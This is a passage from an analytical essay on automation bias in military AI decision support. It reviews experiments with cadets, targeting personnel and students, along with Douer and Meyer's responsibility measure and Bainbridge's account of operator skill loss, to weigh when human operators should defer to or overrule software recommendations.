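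### How reliance varies with knowledge of AI

Most early experiments were small and had nothing to do with war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, on a military task. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

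Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, and some of its features were hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In rounds without a recommendation, their first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

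Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted probability of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, who knew nothing about AI and were somewhat wary of it. It rose to 25 per cent for people in the middle, who knew a little, and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

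These percentages don't measure automation bias directly, because they include people who used the algorithm well by switching from a wrong answer to a right one. The researchers also looked at whether changes were improvements, which matters more. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes prompted by an algorithm were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with more. The more knowledgeable people in this group seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad.

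The curve is least certain at the top, because only 25 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly and few scored near the maximum on the whole index. The fall from 25 to 16 per cent therefore applies to a small and unusual group.

The task was also hard for ordinary people. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given them 2.5. It is reasonable for someone doing little better than chance to follow an algorithm that researchers say has been extensively tested. The advice was wrong about half the time, but respondents had no way of knowing this. Some apparent over-reliance in such an experiment may therefore be a reasonable response to a false description of the algorithm.

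The human adviser also influenced respondents considerably. When they believed that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, they changed their answers most often for the human analyst. Among advisers still in training, they preferred the algorithm. So people do not simply defer to machines over humans, and a wrong recommendation from a well-regarded analyst might have done as much damage as one from an algorithm.

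### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

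The error count includes only the five easier rounds, and only when respondents had advice from the algorithm. In those rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to identify it with their guide. In some harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could have checked the advice.

| Result | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
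| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted probability of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and fourth rows describe the same behaviour but divide it by different totals. The 3.9 per cent is a share of all the trials counted, including those in which the algorithm was right. The 8.3 per cent covers only trials with wrong advice, and the researchers adjusted it for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The 8.3 per cent is more useful for judging whether a person will stop a bad recommendation. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap.

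The table appears to show, as Kahn and colleagues conclude, that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Its totals give reason for doubt, because they seem to include every easier round with AI advice, even when the algorithm agreed with the person's first answer. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 trials, compared with 516 in the table. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, compared with 1,592 in the table.

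The researchers count someone as following advice only if they change their answer to match it. If the total includes trials where the first answer already matched the advice, a cadet who identifies an aircraft correctly, learns that the algorithm agrees, and keeps the answer counts as having rejected right advice. The figures of 44 and 45 per cent would then include a great deal of ordinary agreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

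The same reasoning makes over-reliance look somewhat worse. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can change the mind only of someone who was right. Someone who was already wrong gets a recommendation that matches their answer, keeps that answer and is counted as having resisted the algorithm. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as good, cadets who started with the right answer switched to a wrong recommendation about 11 per cent of the time, and members of the public about 35 per cent. These are rough estimates, since the practice rounds had no time limit. Cadets still did much better than the public, but the estimates make it less clear that people reject too much advice rather than too little.

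#### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to error. This is plausible because all cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and they scored 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public.

The regression does little to support this explanation. Being at West Point reduced the odds of following wrong advice by about 60 per cent after the adjustments, but neither background in AI nor practice scores made a significant difference. The analysis tested only for a straight-line effect of background, so it could have missed a curved one like that in the earlier study. The regression does not identify what about the cadets protected them.

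There are other possible explanations. The cadets were at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the analysis did not adjust for country. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread and many people had seen them make mistakes. The researchers argue that the gap in time should not matter much because the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about new technology. That argument is reasonable for identifying aircraft by their wings and tails, but weaker for deciding whether to believe an algorithm.

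#### What the task left out

The cadets are future officers, and most had never defended a base or approved a strike. They received a course bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the available points for completing the survey. Correct answers earned nothing extra, and mistakes had no consequences. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because real danger might make operators check more carefully or accept the first answer offered.

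The experiment could not test omission errors either. Respondents could change their answers only just after receiving a recommendation, so the researchers never saw what people did when a system failed to warn them. In the crew experiment, omission errors were the ones that training failed to reduce. An operator who resists false labels might still overlook an unlabelled truck full of attackers.

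The order of events may also have helped the cadets. They identified the aircraft themselves before they saw the advice, and the survey reminded them of their first answer before asking for the final one. The operator at the base sees the truck labeled "hostile" from the start and may never form an independent view. Because the cadets already had an answer to defend, the experiment probably understates how much a recommendation influences people who see it first.

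### Decisions to shoot or approve a strike

Identifying an aircraft is only part of a decision to use force. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to decide whether to shoot (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission 500 metres away. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached the soldiers, carrying an object such as a rifle, a camera or a phone. The cadets could fire by clicking a mouse, but their orders required positive identification of hostile intent. Carrying a gun was not enough to establish that intent, because civilians in the area also carried weapons.

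Each cadet watched 12 clips. Some had no labels, some had correct labels in the style of object-recognition software, and some had incorrect ones. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted what they could see and gave the software little weight.

With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that software always influences the person who uses it. The labels identified objects and included no instruction to shoot, so they were more like the status displays in the earlier icing experiment than the command displays. The cadets could also see the stranger for themselves. If the video had shown only a vehicle from above, they might have had little choice but to use the label.

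*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is a much larger study and comes closer to the work of a targeting staff. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage.

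Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. More detailed information removed the difference. He reports no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal and ethical scholars for often assuming without evidence that people will defer to targeting software. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

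The finding matters because the participants were military personnel deciding whether to approve a strike. It counts against the idea that soldiers are especially inclined to trust machines. It does not settle whether they approve too many strikes, because the comparison is between human and software recommendations, not between the participants' decisions and the correct ones. Suppose that half of the strikes proposed by each source deserve approval, and officers approve 80 per cent of those proposed by a human and 70 per cent of those proposed by software. They would be more sceptical of the software but would still wrongly approve at least 20 of every 100 strikes it proposed.

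For the same reason, removing the difference may not be an improvement. More information corrects an unfair suspicion if the software is as accurate as a human analyst, but it removes a suspicion that was protecting people if the software is less accurate. The abstract describes the evaluations as more thoughtful when the system provided an explanation, which is encouraging, but the value of an explanation depends on whether it helps people reject the wrong strikes in particular.

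### What officers say they trust

Senior officers have more say than cadets in how an army uses AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the United States draws its generals and admirals. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which each officer rated several descriptions with randomly combined features, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature mattered.

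The officers imagined a large war against an equally strong enemy, in which the U.S. Army used a new AI technology. The descriptions differed in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian casualties and the rules that governed it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.62 for the next level and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that collected intelligence and 0.66 for those that protected forces, and lower for systems used in strikes. Officers also trusted a system more if it left some control to humans or came under international regulation.

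Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members uncritically defer to machines. The officers did distinguish between systems, mostly in sensible ways. It makes sense to trust a precise system more and to be warier of one that kills. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account of his research, describes service members as questioning the merits of teaming up with machines.

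But the officers rated descriptions of systems and never had to act on a recommendation. In the West Point study, cadets and the public expressed almost the same trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who would follow its advice. An officer's stated caution is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a recommendation under time pressure.

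People may also rely on a system without ever deciding to trust it. In February 2026, two researchers at the Wharton business school introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for this. According to The Straits Times, they define it as when a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". This goes further than giving in after a disagreement, because an operator would sincerely believe that they had judged a truck to be hostile themselves, and would not feel overruled by the software.

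The military experiments may have missed this kind of surrender, because researchers can see a change from one answer to another but not a judgement that never formed. To detect it, they would have to compare people who see wrong advice first with people who never see it, when the evidence contradicts the advice. The early flight experiments included this comparison, and aided students did worse. The Australian experiment also included it, in the clips without labels, and showed no difference. The result seems to depend heavily on the task, particularly on whether people can easily see the evidence for themselves.

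### How a small error rate adds up

The experiments support the claim that people sometimes follow wrong advice when evidence against it is available, but not that human reviewers usually approve whatever a system recommends. Most cadets who received wrong advice did not follow it, and the Israeli personnel were harder to persuade when the proposal came from software.

A small error rate can still cause many deaths if there are enough recommendations. The expected number of wrong recommendations that people approve is

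N × w × f

Here N is the number of recommendations, w is the share that are wrong, and f is the probability that a person follows a wrong one. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 per cent are wrong, reviewers who perform like the cadets (f = 8.3 per cent) would approve about 8 of the 100 mistakes. Reviewers who perform like the public (f = 18.2 per cent) would approve about 18.

Shereshevsky illustrates how much N could change. A traditional process led by humans might identify 100 targets a year, while an AI system might generate 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose 10 per cent of the targets are wrong in both cases. If commanders approved every target in the traditional process, they would approve 10 mistakes a year. Reviewers of the AI system who caught more than nine mistakes in ten, as the cadets did, would still approve about 150 a year.

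A defender of the system can answer that it would also find thousands of real targets. Even if reviewers rejected half of the correct recommendations, mistakes would make up less than 2 per cent of approved strikes, compared with 10 per cent in the traditional process. Whether this is progress depends on what the extra strikes achieve. With the system, an army would kill fewer people by mistake if it needed to destroy a fixed number of targets, but more if it struck everything the system found, even though each strike would be more likely to be correct.

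Rejected warnings add up in the same way. If the software correctly warns of an attack 100 times and operators ignore 5 of the warnings, the base is exposed five times. How suspicious operators should be therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as does the threshold for engaging.

These sums treat f as fixed, which is probably too simple. The cadets reviewed only ten aircraft, while an operator may review recommendations all day. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate. If that holds in targeting, a better system would lower w but raise f, and the number of approved mistakes would fall proportionally less than w.

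## Why stronger systems leave the operator with less to contribute

An operator can follow wrong advice without reasoning badly. Suppose the software at the base classifies 95 per cent of vehicles correctly and the operator, working alone, 80 per cent. If the operator cannot tell which 5 per cent the software gets wrong, they will be most accurate if they always agree with it. They will then approve all of its mistakes, but make only a quarter as many as they would alone. This is not automation bias, because they rely on the software exactly as much as its accuracy warrants. But they contribute nothing, since the results would be the same without them.

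### When a weaker judge should still object

An operator who overrules more accurate software whenever they disagree will introduce more mistakes than they correct. Suppose the software correctly identifies 95% of both hostile and non-hostile vehicles, the operator correctly identifies 80% of both, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 230 out of 1,000 vehicles. The software would be right on 190 of these and the operator on 40, so always overruling the software would correct 40 mistakes and introduce 190.

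However, an average of 80 per cent can hide cases in which the operator does much better. An operator who knows the truck that delivers bread every Tuesday may be right about familiar vehicles like this 99 per cent of the time. If the software is still right about 95 per cent of them, the operator has about an 84 per cent chance of being right when the two disagree (odds of 99 to 19). Under these assumptions, the operator should overrule the software whenever they are more accurate than it is on that kind of vehicle. Always agreeing is best only for an operator who cannot pick out such cases. If the software were right 99.9 per cent of the time, there would probably be very few such cases.

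Counting correct answers also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The table compares two policies for the same 1,000 vehicles, with the harm of missing an attacker again set at 10.

| Policy | Civilian vehicles struck | Attackers missed | Total harm if striking a civilian costs 10 | Total harm if striking a civilian costs 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the software | 25 | 25 | 500 | 2,500 |
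| Fire only if the operator agrees with a "hostile" label | 5 | 120 | 1,250 | 1,650 |

If striking a civilian and sparing a hostile vehicle are equally bad, the operator's veto does more harm than good. If striking a civilian is nine times as bad, the veto is worth having, even though the operator is a much weaker judge than the software. A vehicle that the software labels "hostile" has a 95 per cent probability of being hostile. The operator's objection lowers this to about 83 per cent, which is below the 90 per cent required before firing under the nine-to-one weighting. The operator's contribution therefore depends on how bad each mistake is as well as on who is more accurate.

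### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to quantify the operator's contribution in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties for which a person must answer, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to outcomes, and they measure the second. They apply the measure to two versions of a weapon that detects and classifies objects by itself, one with a human in the loop and one with a human on the loop. The operator can order an attack even on an object that the software has classified as harmless.

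In both versions the operator makes the final decision on every object. Douer and Meyer ask how well someone could predict that decision from the software's classification alone. If the prediction would always be right, the operator's share is zero, whatever their formal authority.

They measure predictability with entropy, which in information theory expresses how uncertain something is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

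Here p(x) is the probability of each possible value of X. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0.

Let X be the operator's choice to engage or hold, and Y the system's classification of the vehicle as hostile or civilian. H(X) is the uncertainty about the operator's choice before anyone knows the classification. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The operator's share is the ratio of the two:

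Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

To calculate the numerator, subtract the entropy of the classification from the joint entropy of the choice and the classification:

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

The 2018 paper prints this formula correctly, but Douer and Meyer's later paper on the experiments mistakenly prints H(X) instead of H(Y) as the last term. With H(X), the formula would give the uncertainty about the classification once the choice is known.

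Suppose the software labels 500 of 1,000 vehicles hostile and the other 500 civilian, and the operator agrees with 95 per cent of the labels in each group.

| | Operator engages | Operator holds |
|---|---|---|
| Software: hostile | 475 | 25 |
| Software: civilian | 25 | 475 |

The labels and the operator's choices are each evenly split, so H(Y) and H(X) are both 1 bit. The four cells have probabilities of 0.475, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.475, which gives a joint entropy of about 1.29 bits. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.29, and dividing by 1 gives a share of 0.29. The share is 0.72 when agreement is 80 per cent and 0.08 when it is 99 per cent.

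A share of 0.29 means that 29 per cent of the uncertainty about the operator's choices remains after the software has given its classification. It is not the proportion of cases that the operator decides, and this operator departs from the software in only 5 per cent of cases. The operator's formal authority is the same whether the share is 0.72 or 0.08.

### What happened in the laboratory

The measure can describe an ideal user or a real one. Douer and Meyer assume that the ideal user is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the system is, then calculate how much weight this user should give to the system and how much to his or her own observations. In two experiments, they compared this ideal with what people did.

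In the first, Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to play a factory quality inspector. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items, which made up 40 per cent of the total, were longer on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A small square turned red if the software classified the item as defective and green if intact. The students accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether they were right. They gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

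For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that a person with a neutral cutoff would classify only about 69 per cent of items correctly from the rectangles alone. The others had an easier version, where the figure was 87 per cent. Every student judged 100 items with a weak system that was right 69 per cent of the time and 100 with a strong one that was right 87 per cent of the time. The first 50 items with each system were mainly for practice.

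| Student's own ability | System | Ideal user's share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

(It is a coincidence that 69 and 87 per cent appear both as accuracies and as shares.)

Both groups contributed less when the system was better, which supports the claim that stronger systems leave people with less to do. However, weak students with the strong system still contributed almost four times the ideal share. They combined the information from the rectangles and the system's coloured square so poorly that they distinguished defective items from intact ones less well than the system did alone. With a neutral cutoff, their performance corresponds to about 84 per cent correct answers, compared with the system's 87 per cent.

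Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. An ideal user who was poor at judging the rectangles' lengths would overrule a green square only if the item was almost two standard deviations longer than the neutral cutoff. In the second experiment, which repeated this condition, students overruled it at about one standard deviation. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it means that a large human share is not always desirable.

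The second experiment tested what happens when a system's cutoff does not match the user's priorities. Thirty students with the difficult rectangles used two strong systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One had a neutral cutoff, which suited the students' scoring rules. The other had a cutoff suited to someone who cared far more about missing a defect. It flagged 99.6 per cent of defective items, but also 65 per cent of intact ones. Its red squares were right only 51 per cent of the time, and its green squares 99 per cent.

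With the neutral system, the ideal share was again 12 per cent, and the students' measured share was 43 per cent. With the other system, the ideal share rose to 73 per cent and the measured share to 85 per cent. A strong system can therefore still leave its user plenty to do if its designers set a cutoff the user would not have chosen. At the base, an operator whose software flags far too many farmers has to redo much of the sorting. If the software is set according to the operator's own values, better software leaves the operator very little to do.

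The students responded to the mismatched system's red squares almost as an ideal user would, but they rejected items it had marked green far too often. The military equivalent would be an operator who fires on a vehicle even though the software, which misses almost no attackers, has raised no alarm.

Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the ideal and measured shares rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, but they did not always match, as the gap between 12 and 46 per cent shows. The participants were mostly engineering students who judged simple shapes and got feedback within seconds. An operator who holds fire may never learn whether the truck carried attackers, and so would find it harder to learn how good they or the software are.

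The students judged their own contribution fairly accurately. Their ratings rose and fell with their measured share, but depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. Douer and Meyer warn that people who feel they make little difference may either interfere too much, to be more involved, or lose the motivation to act when they should.

### What the measure leaves out

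Two hypothetical operators use the 95 per cent accurate software, and each agrees with it 95 per cent of the time. The first overturns exactly the 50 labels in 1,000 that are wrong, and gets every vehicle right. The second overturns 50 labels at random. On average, this corrects two or three mistakes and makes 47 or 48 correct labels wrong, which reduces accuracy from 95 to 90.5 per cent. If both operators spread their reversals evenly between the two labels, each has a share of 0.29.

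The measure cannot tell them apart because it includes only the labels and the choices, not the truth about the vehicles. An operator who tossed a coin would have a share of 1, the highest possible, because the label would not help predict the result. Even an operator who always did the opposite of what the software advised would have a share of 0.

The measure also ignores how much a decision matters. Suppose an operator overturns only one label in 1,000, and that label would have led to a strike on a bus full of schoolchildren. The operator's share of causal responsibility would be about 0.01, but most people would still want a human in that role. Douer and Meyer offer the measure as an estimate of how meaningful human involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. The premise is reasonable, but a low share does not by itself show that the human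 could be removed without loss.

The measure also averages over many decisions, and Douer and Meyer acknowledge that it cannot assess responsibility for a single past event. They describe another model that can, which gives a person's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made that person's action decisive. If an operator approved a strike that a refusal would have stopped, the approval was already decisive, so N is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 1. If two officers approved the strike and either approval was enough, each approval would have been decisive only if the other officer had refused, so N is 1 and each officer's responsibility is one half. The same operator can therefore have an average share of 0.08 over a year and full causal responsibility for one strike, so an investigator can't use the low average to excuse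 the operator for that strike.

Moral responsibility also depends on what the operator knew, what they could have found out and how carefully they looked, so neither number settles it. The second operator, who overturns labels at random, is reckless. So is an operator who approves everything without looking, even if the software is so accurate that careful checking would rarely have changed the result.

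### How an operator loses the ability to check

Douer and Meyer treat the abilities of the human and the system as fixed in their model, and recommend repeating the calculation at different times if learning or fatigue could change the result. Over a career, the change may be much greater, because using the software can erode the operator's ability to work without it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. It deals mainly with industrial plants where automatic systems ran the process and people took over when something went wrong. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, but leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and operators now have less practice for them.

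According to Bainbridge, physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently if they rarely need it. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may therefore no longer have the skill to run it when it fails. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running the process manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. If the same happens at the base, an early trial could give too favourable a picture, because its operators would have learned to read drone footage before the labels existed. Their successors might never have classified a truck unaided.

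Operators also lose their grasp of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that people about to take manual control of a plant might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act on minimal information. An operator at the base who looks up only when the software raises an alarm will not know that six similar trucks have already turned round at the same junction, though one who has followed the road all morning may.

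A plant installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She points out that the computer may work faster than the person, consider more factors and apply more precise criteria, so the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear how the same judgement can tell which results to accept.

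The problem is less severe when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Software might search hours of footage to find one armed truck, while a person could confirm the gun in a few seconds. Bainbridge's argument applies best to recommendations that combine many weak signals, such as a vehicle's route, its speed and the phones inside it. Each signal may look harmless by itself, so the operator has nothing simple to confirm.

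Bainbridge argues from industrial experience and earlier research, and does not measure how quickly military skills fade. Operators may also resist losing their role. She mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. People who refuse to depend on a system do not necessarily perform better. In one study she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

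#### When skill loss makes deference rational

Skill loss changes the earlier calculation even if the software stays the same. Suppose the operator's accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent through lack of practice. When the software labels a vehicle hostile and the operator objects, the probability that it is hostile is now about 93 per cent, up from 83. If striking a civilian is nine times as bad as missing an attacker, the threshold for striking is still 90 per cent, so the operator's objection no longer justifies holding fire.

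An operator who defers to the software for years can lose the skill to judge without it, so deference that was unwise at first can become the best policy. In a test at this stage, the software would clearly outperform the operator, and a commander might take this as proof that the operator had never been much use.

The operator may lose independent information as well as skill. Douer and Meyer assume in their model of the weapon that the human and the machine observe different properties of the object, such as its visible shape and its electromagnetic signature. This makes their mistakes independent, so a disagreement is informative. But the operator at the base watches the truck through the same camera that supplies the software. If dust makes a bundle of pipes look like a gun barrel, it may mislead both. Their agreement then adds little evidence, and a veto will catch fewer mistakes than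 the table suggests.

In the extreme case, the operator has no information except the system's output. Douer and Meyer recall an example of a person in an isolated room who authorises a weapon to fire by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The person actively approves every shot, but the light fully determines the approvals. Bainbridge thought that if a person only passes on a computer's instructions, the computer could just as well trigger a more reliable device.

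#### Why good software discourages checking

Even operators who have the necessary skill and information may stop using them. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed experiments from healthcare and other fields. It found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically when they were making a diagnosis and the advice was hard to check. Many researchers had previously thought of the bias as a problem of multitasking. Lyell and Coiera concluded that it appears to be associated with the mental effort a decision demands. The evidence is uneven because studies report automation bias in very different ways, and few give the statistical significance of the effect compared with a control group.

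A system's good record may also discourage operators from checking it. Bainbridge warned that operators will not monitor a system effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested how software warnings affect people's checking. Final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system that could warn them about dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings greatly reduced their errors, but when the software failed to warn them or gave a wrong warning, they made omission and commission errors. According to a later summary of the experiment, incorrect advice in the simpler cases increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with having no software.

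Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, studied how people used drug references, where they could check the software's advice. Fewer participants opened the relevant references when the software gave incorrect advice than when they had no software. Those who spent less time on the references made more errors. The participants had the evidence available, so neither lost skill nor missing information caused the problem.

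It can still make sense to check good software less often. If each check takes three minutes and one label in 20 is wrong, an operator who checks every label will find a mistake about once an hour. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding a mistake will take about 50 hours. An operator with other duties may reasonably spend that time on them, at least when a mistake would do little harm. When a mistake could kill a family in a truck, 50 hours of checking may be justified. But Bainbridge cites research on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.

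### Deferring to the system's authority

Some people do check a system's advice, find evidence against it and follow it anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls this strong automation bias. In the weak form, someone follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. An operator shows the weak form by accepting the label "hostile" without looking at footage of children in the back of the truck, and the strong form by seeing the children and still accepting the label.

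The three Delft researchers regard the weak form as a kind of negligence. The strong form involves epistemic deference, which they define as treating another agent's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent. They accept that such deference can be rational, particularly when a system is much better than people at a task that people cannot verify. They object when operators defer despite having evidence that a recommendation is wrong, or when they could work this out from what they have seen.

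Deferring to a system out of modesty can still be automation bias. Many of these operators may have seen the evidence but doubt their own reading of it and believe the system is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. The software rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the software was trained on too few people with this kind of income, but follows its rating because it has usually been accurate. The officer is biased because they had a specific reason to distrust the software in this case.

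The reply is convincing for cases like this one, and it matches the standard of justified reliance. An operator who knows that the software was trained on desert footage should trust its label less among olive groves, even if they are unsure what they see there. The reply does not cover an operator who has no such reason for doubt and knows only that the software is right more often than they are.

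This makes strong automation bias hard to identify in an experiment. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a contradictory recommendation. The change improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 cases, about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, as strong automation bias.

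Such a count depends too much on the outcome. A doctor who defers to a system that is right nine times in ten will sometimes give up a correct view, and this alone does not show misplaced trust. The comparison between 38 and 29 is more informative. It shows that switching did more harm than good in this experiment, though not whether the experts had reason to know this at the time.

Another experiment they cite, by Klingbeil and colleagues, gives clearer evidence that the source of advice can matter by itself. Participants studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate with them in a game. Of those who thought this very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated when they received no advice. With advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI, 44 per cent did. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The Israeli personnel in *Black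 Box Warfare*, by contrast, approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers, so this preference for AI advice may not apply to targeting.

#### What deference does to the person who defers

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias also undermines the operator's autonomy. One of their arguments is that it can lead operators to act against their own beliefs. For example, a radiologist sees two recognised warning signs of cancer and judges that a growth is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the software classified the growth as benign. The researchers acknowledge that this argument applies only to people who are sufficiently confident in their own assessment. Someone who sincerely believes that the software is more likely to be right acts consistently by following it.

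For less confident people, one test is whether their trust responds to experience. One mistake need not change anyone's view of a generally reliable system. But if an operator repeatedly gives up correct judgements for wrong recommendations and trusts the system as much as before, it is doubtful whether they can still revise their beliefs about it. The test is useful because it examines a pattern of decisions. It is also demanding for armed forces, since operators can revise their trust only if somebody tells them which vehicles were really hostile.

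A further argument is organisational. When operators see that a system performs well, they rely on it more, which gives it more authority. They then have fewer opportunities to weigh evidence and detect errors, so they lose both skill and confidence in their own judgement. Rules that discourage disagreement can reinforce this process. Eventually operators may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. Bainbridge described how operators lose the ability to take over, and the Delft researchers add that they can also lose the willingness. The researchers argue for this link mainly on conceptual grounds, so how often it happens remains an open question.

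Jovchevski and colleagues' moral argument concerns the people a decision affects. The operator's role is to weigh the reasons for and against a particular strike, such as what a targeted truck is carrying and who is near it. An operator who defers to the system against the evidence relies instead on the fact that it has usually been right, which Jovchevski and colleagues consider insufficient when lives are at stake. They suggest that a wrongful death caused in this way is more morally troubling than the same death caused by a fully autonomous system.

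A farmer's family might see it differently. If operators relying on their own judgement would misclassify 200 vehicles in 1,000 and the software only 50, deferring to the software would protect many more farmers. An operator who defers for this reason is showing concern for them, and the software's reliability is part of the case for or against firing. The Delft argument is stronger against an operator who treats reliability as a reason to stop thinking about the children in the back of the truck. The software may never have been tested on such a case, and its average accuracy would then be a poor guide to whether to fire.

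Under their definition of bias, evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the expertise appropriate to the role could recognise, with enough effort, that it contradicts the advice. A single operator who has forgotten how to read a radar track can therefore still count as biased for missing what it shows. But if armies stopped teaching the skill and no operator was expected to have it, the track would no longer be accessible evidence. Operators who missed what it showed would then be dependent rather than biased, and warning them about automation bias would not help them read it.

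## What makes a recommendation hard to refuse

An operator who has the skill to see that a recommendation is wrong, and who trusts their own judgement, may still follow it. They may have orders to follow it, lack the time to check it, or fear what will happen to them if they refuse.

### Binding by order, in practice and by justification

A recommendation is hard to refuse when a procedure requires people to follow it. Suppose the base's standing instructions direct the operator to engage any vehicle that the software labels hostile within 500 metres of the gate. Someone higher up has already decided how far to rely on the software, so an operator who fires under this rule has not misjudged it. A milder rule might forbid further checks on any label above a certain confidence score.

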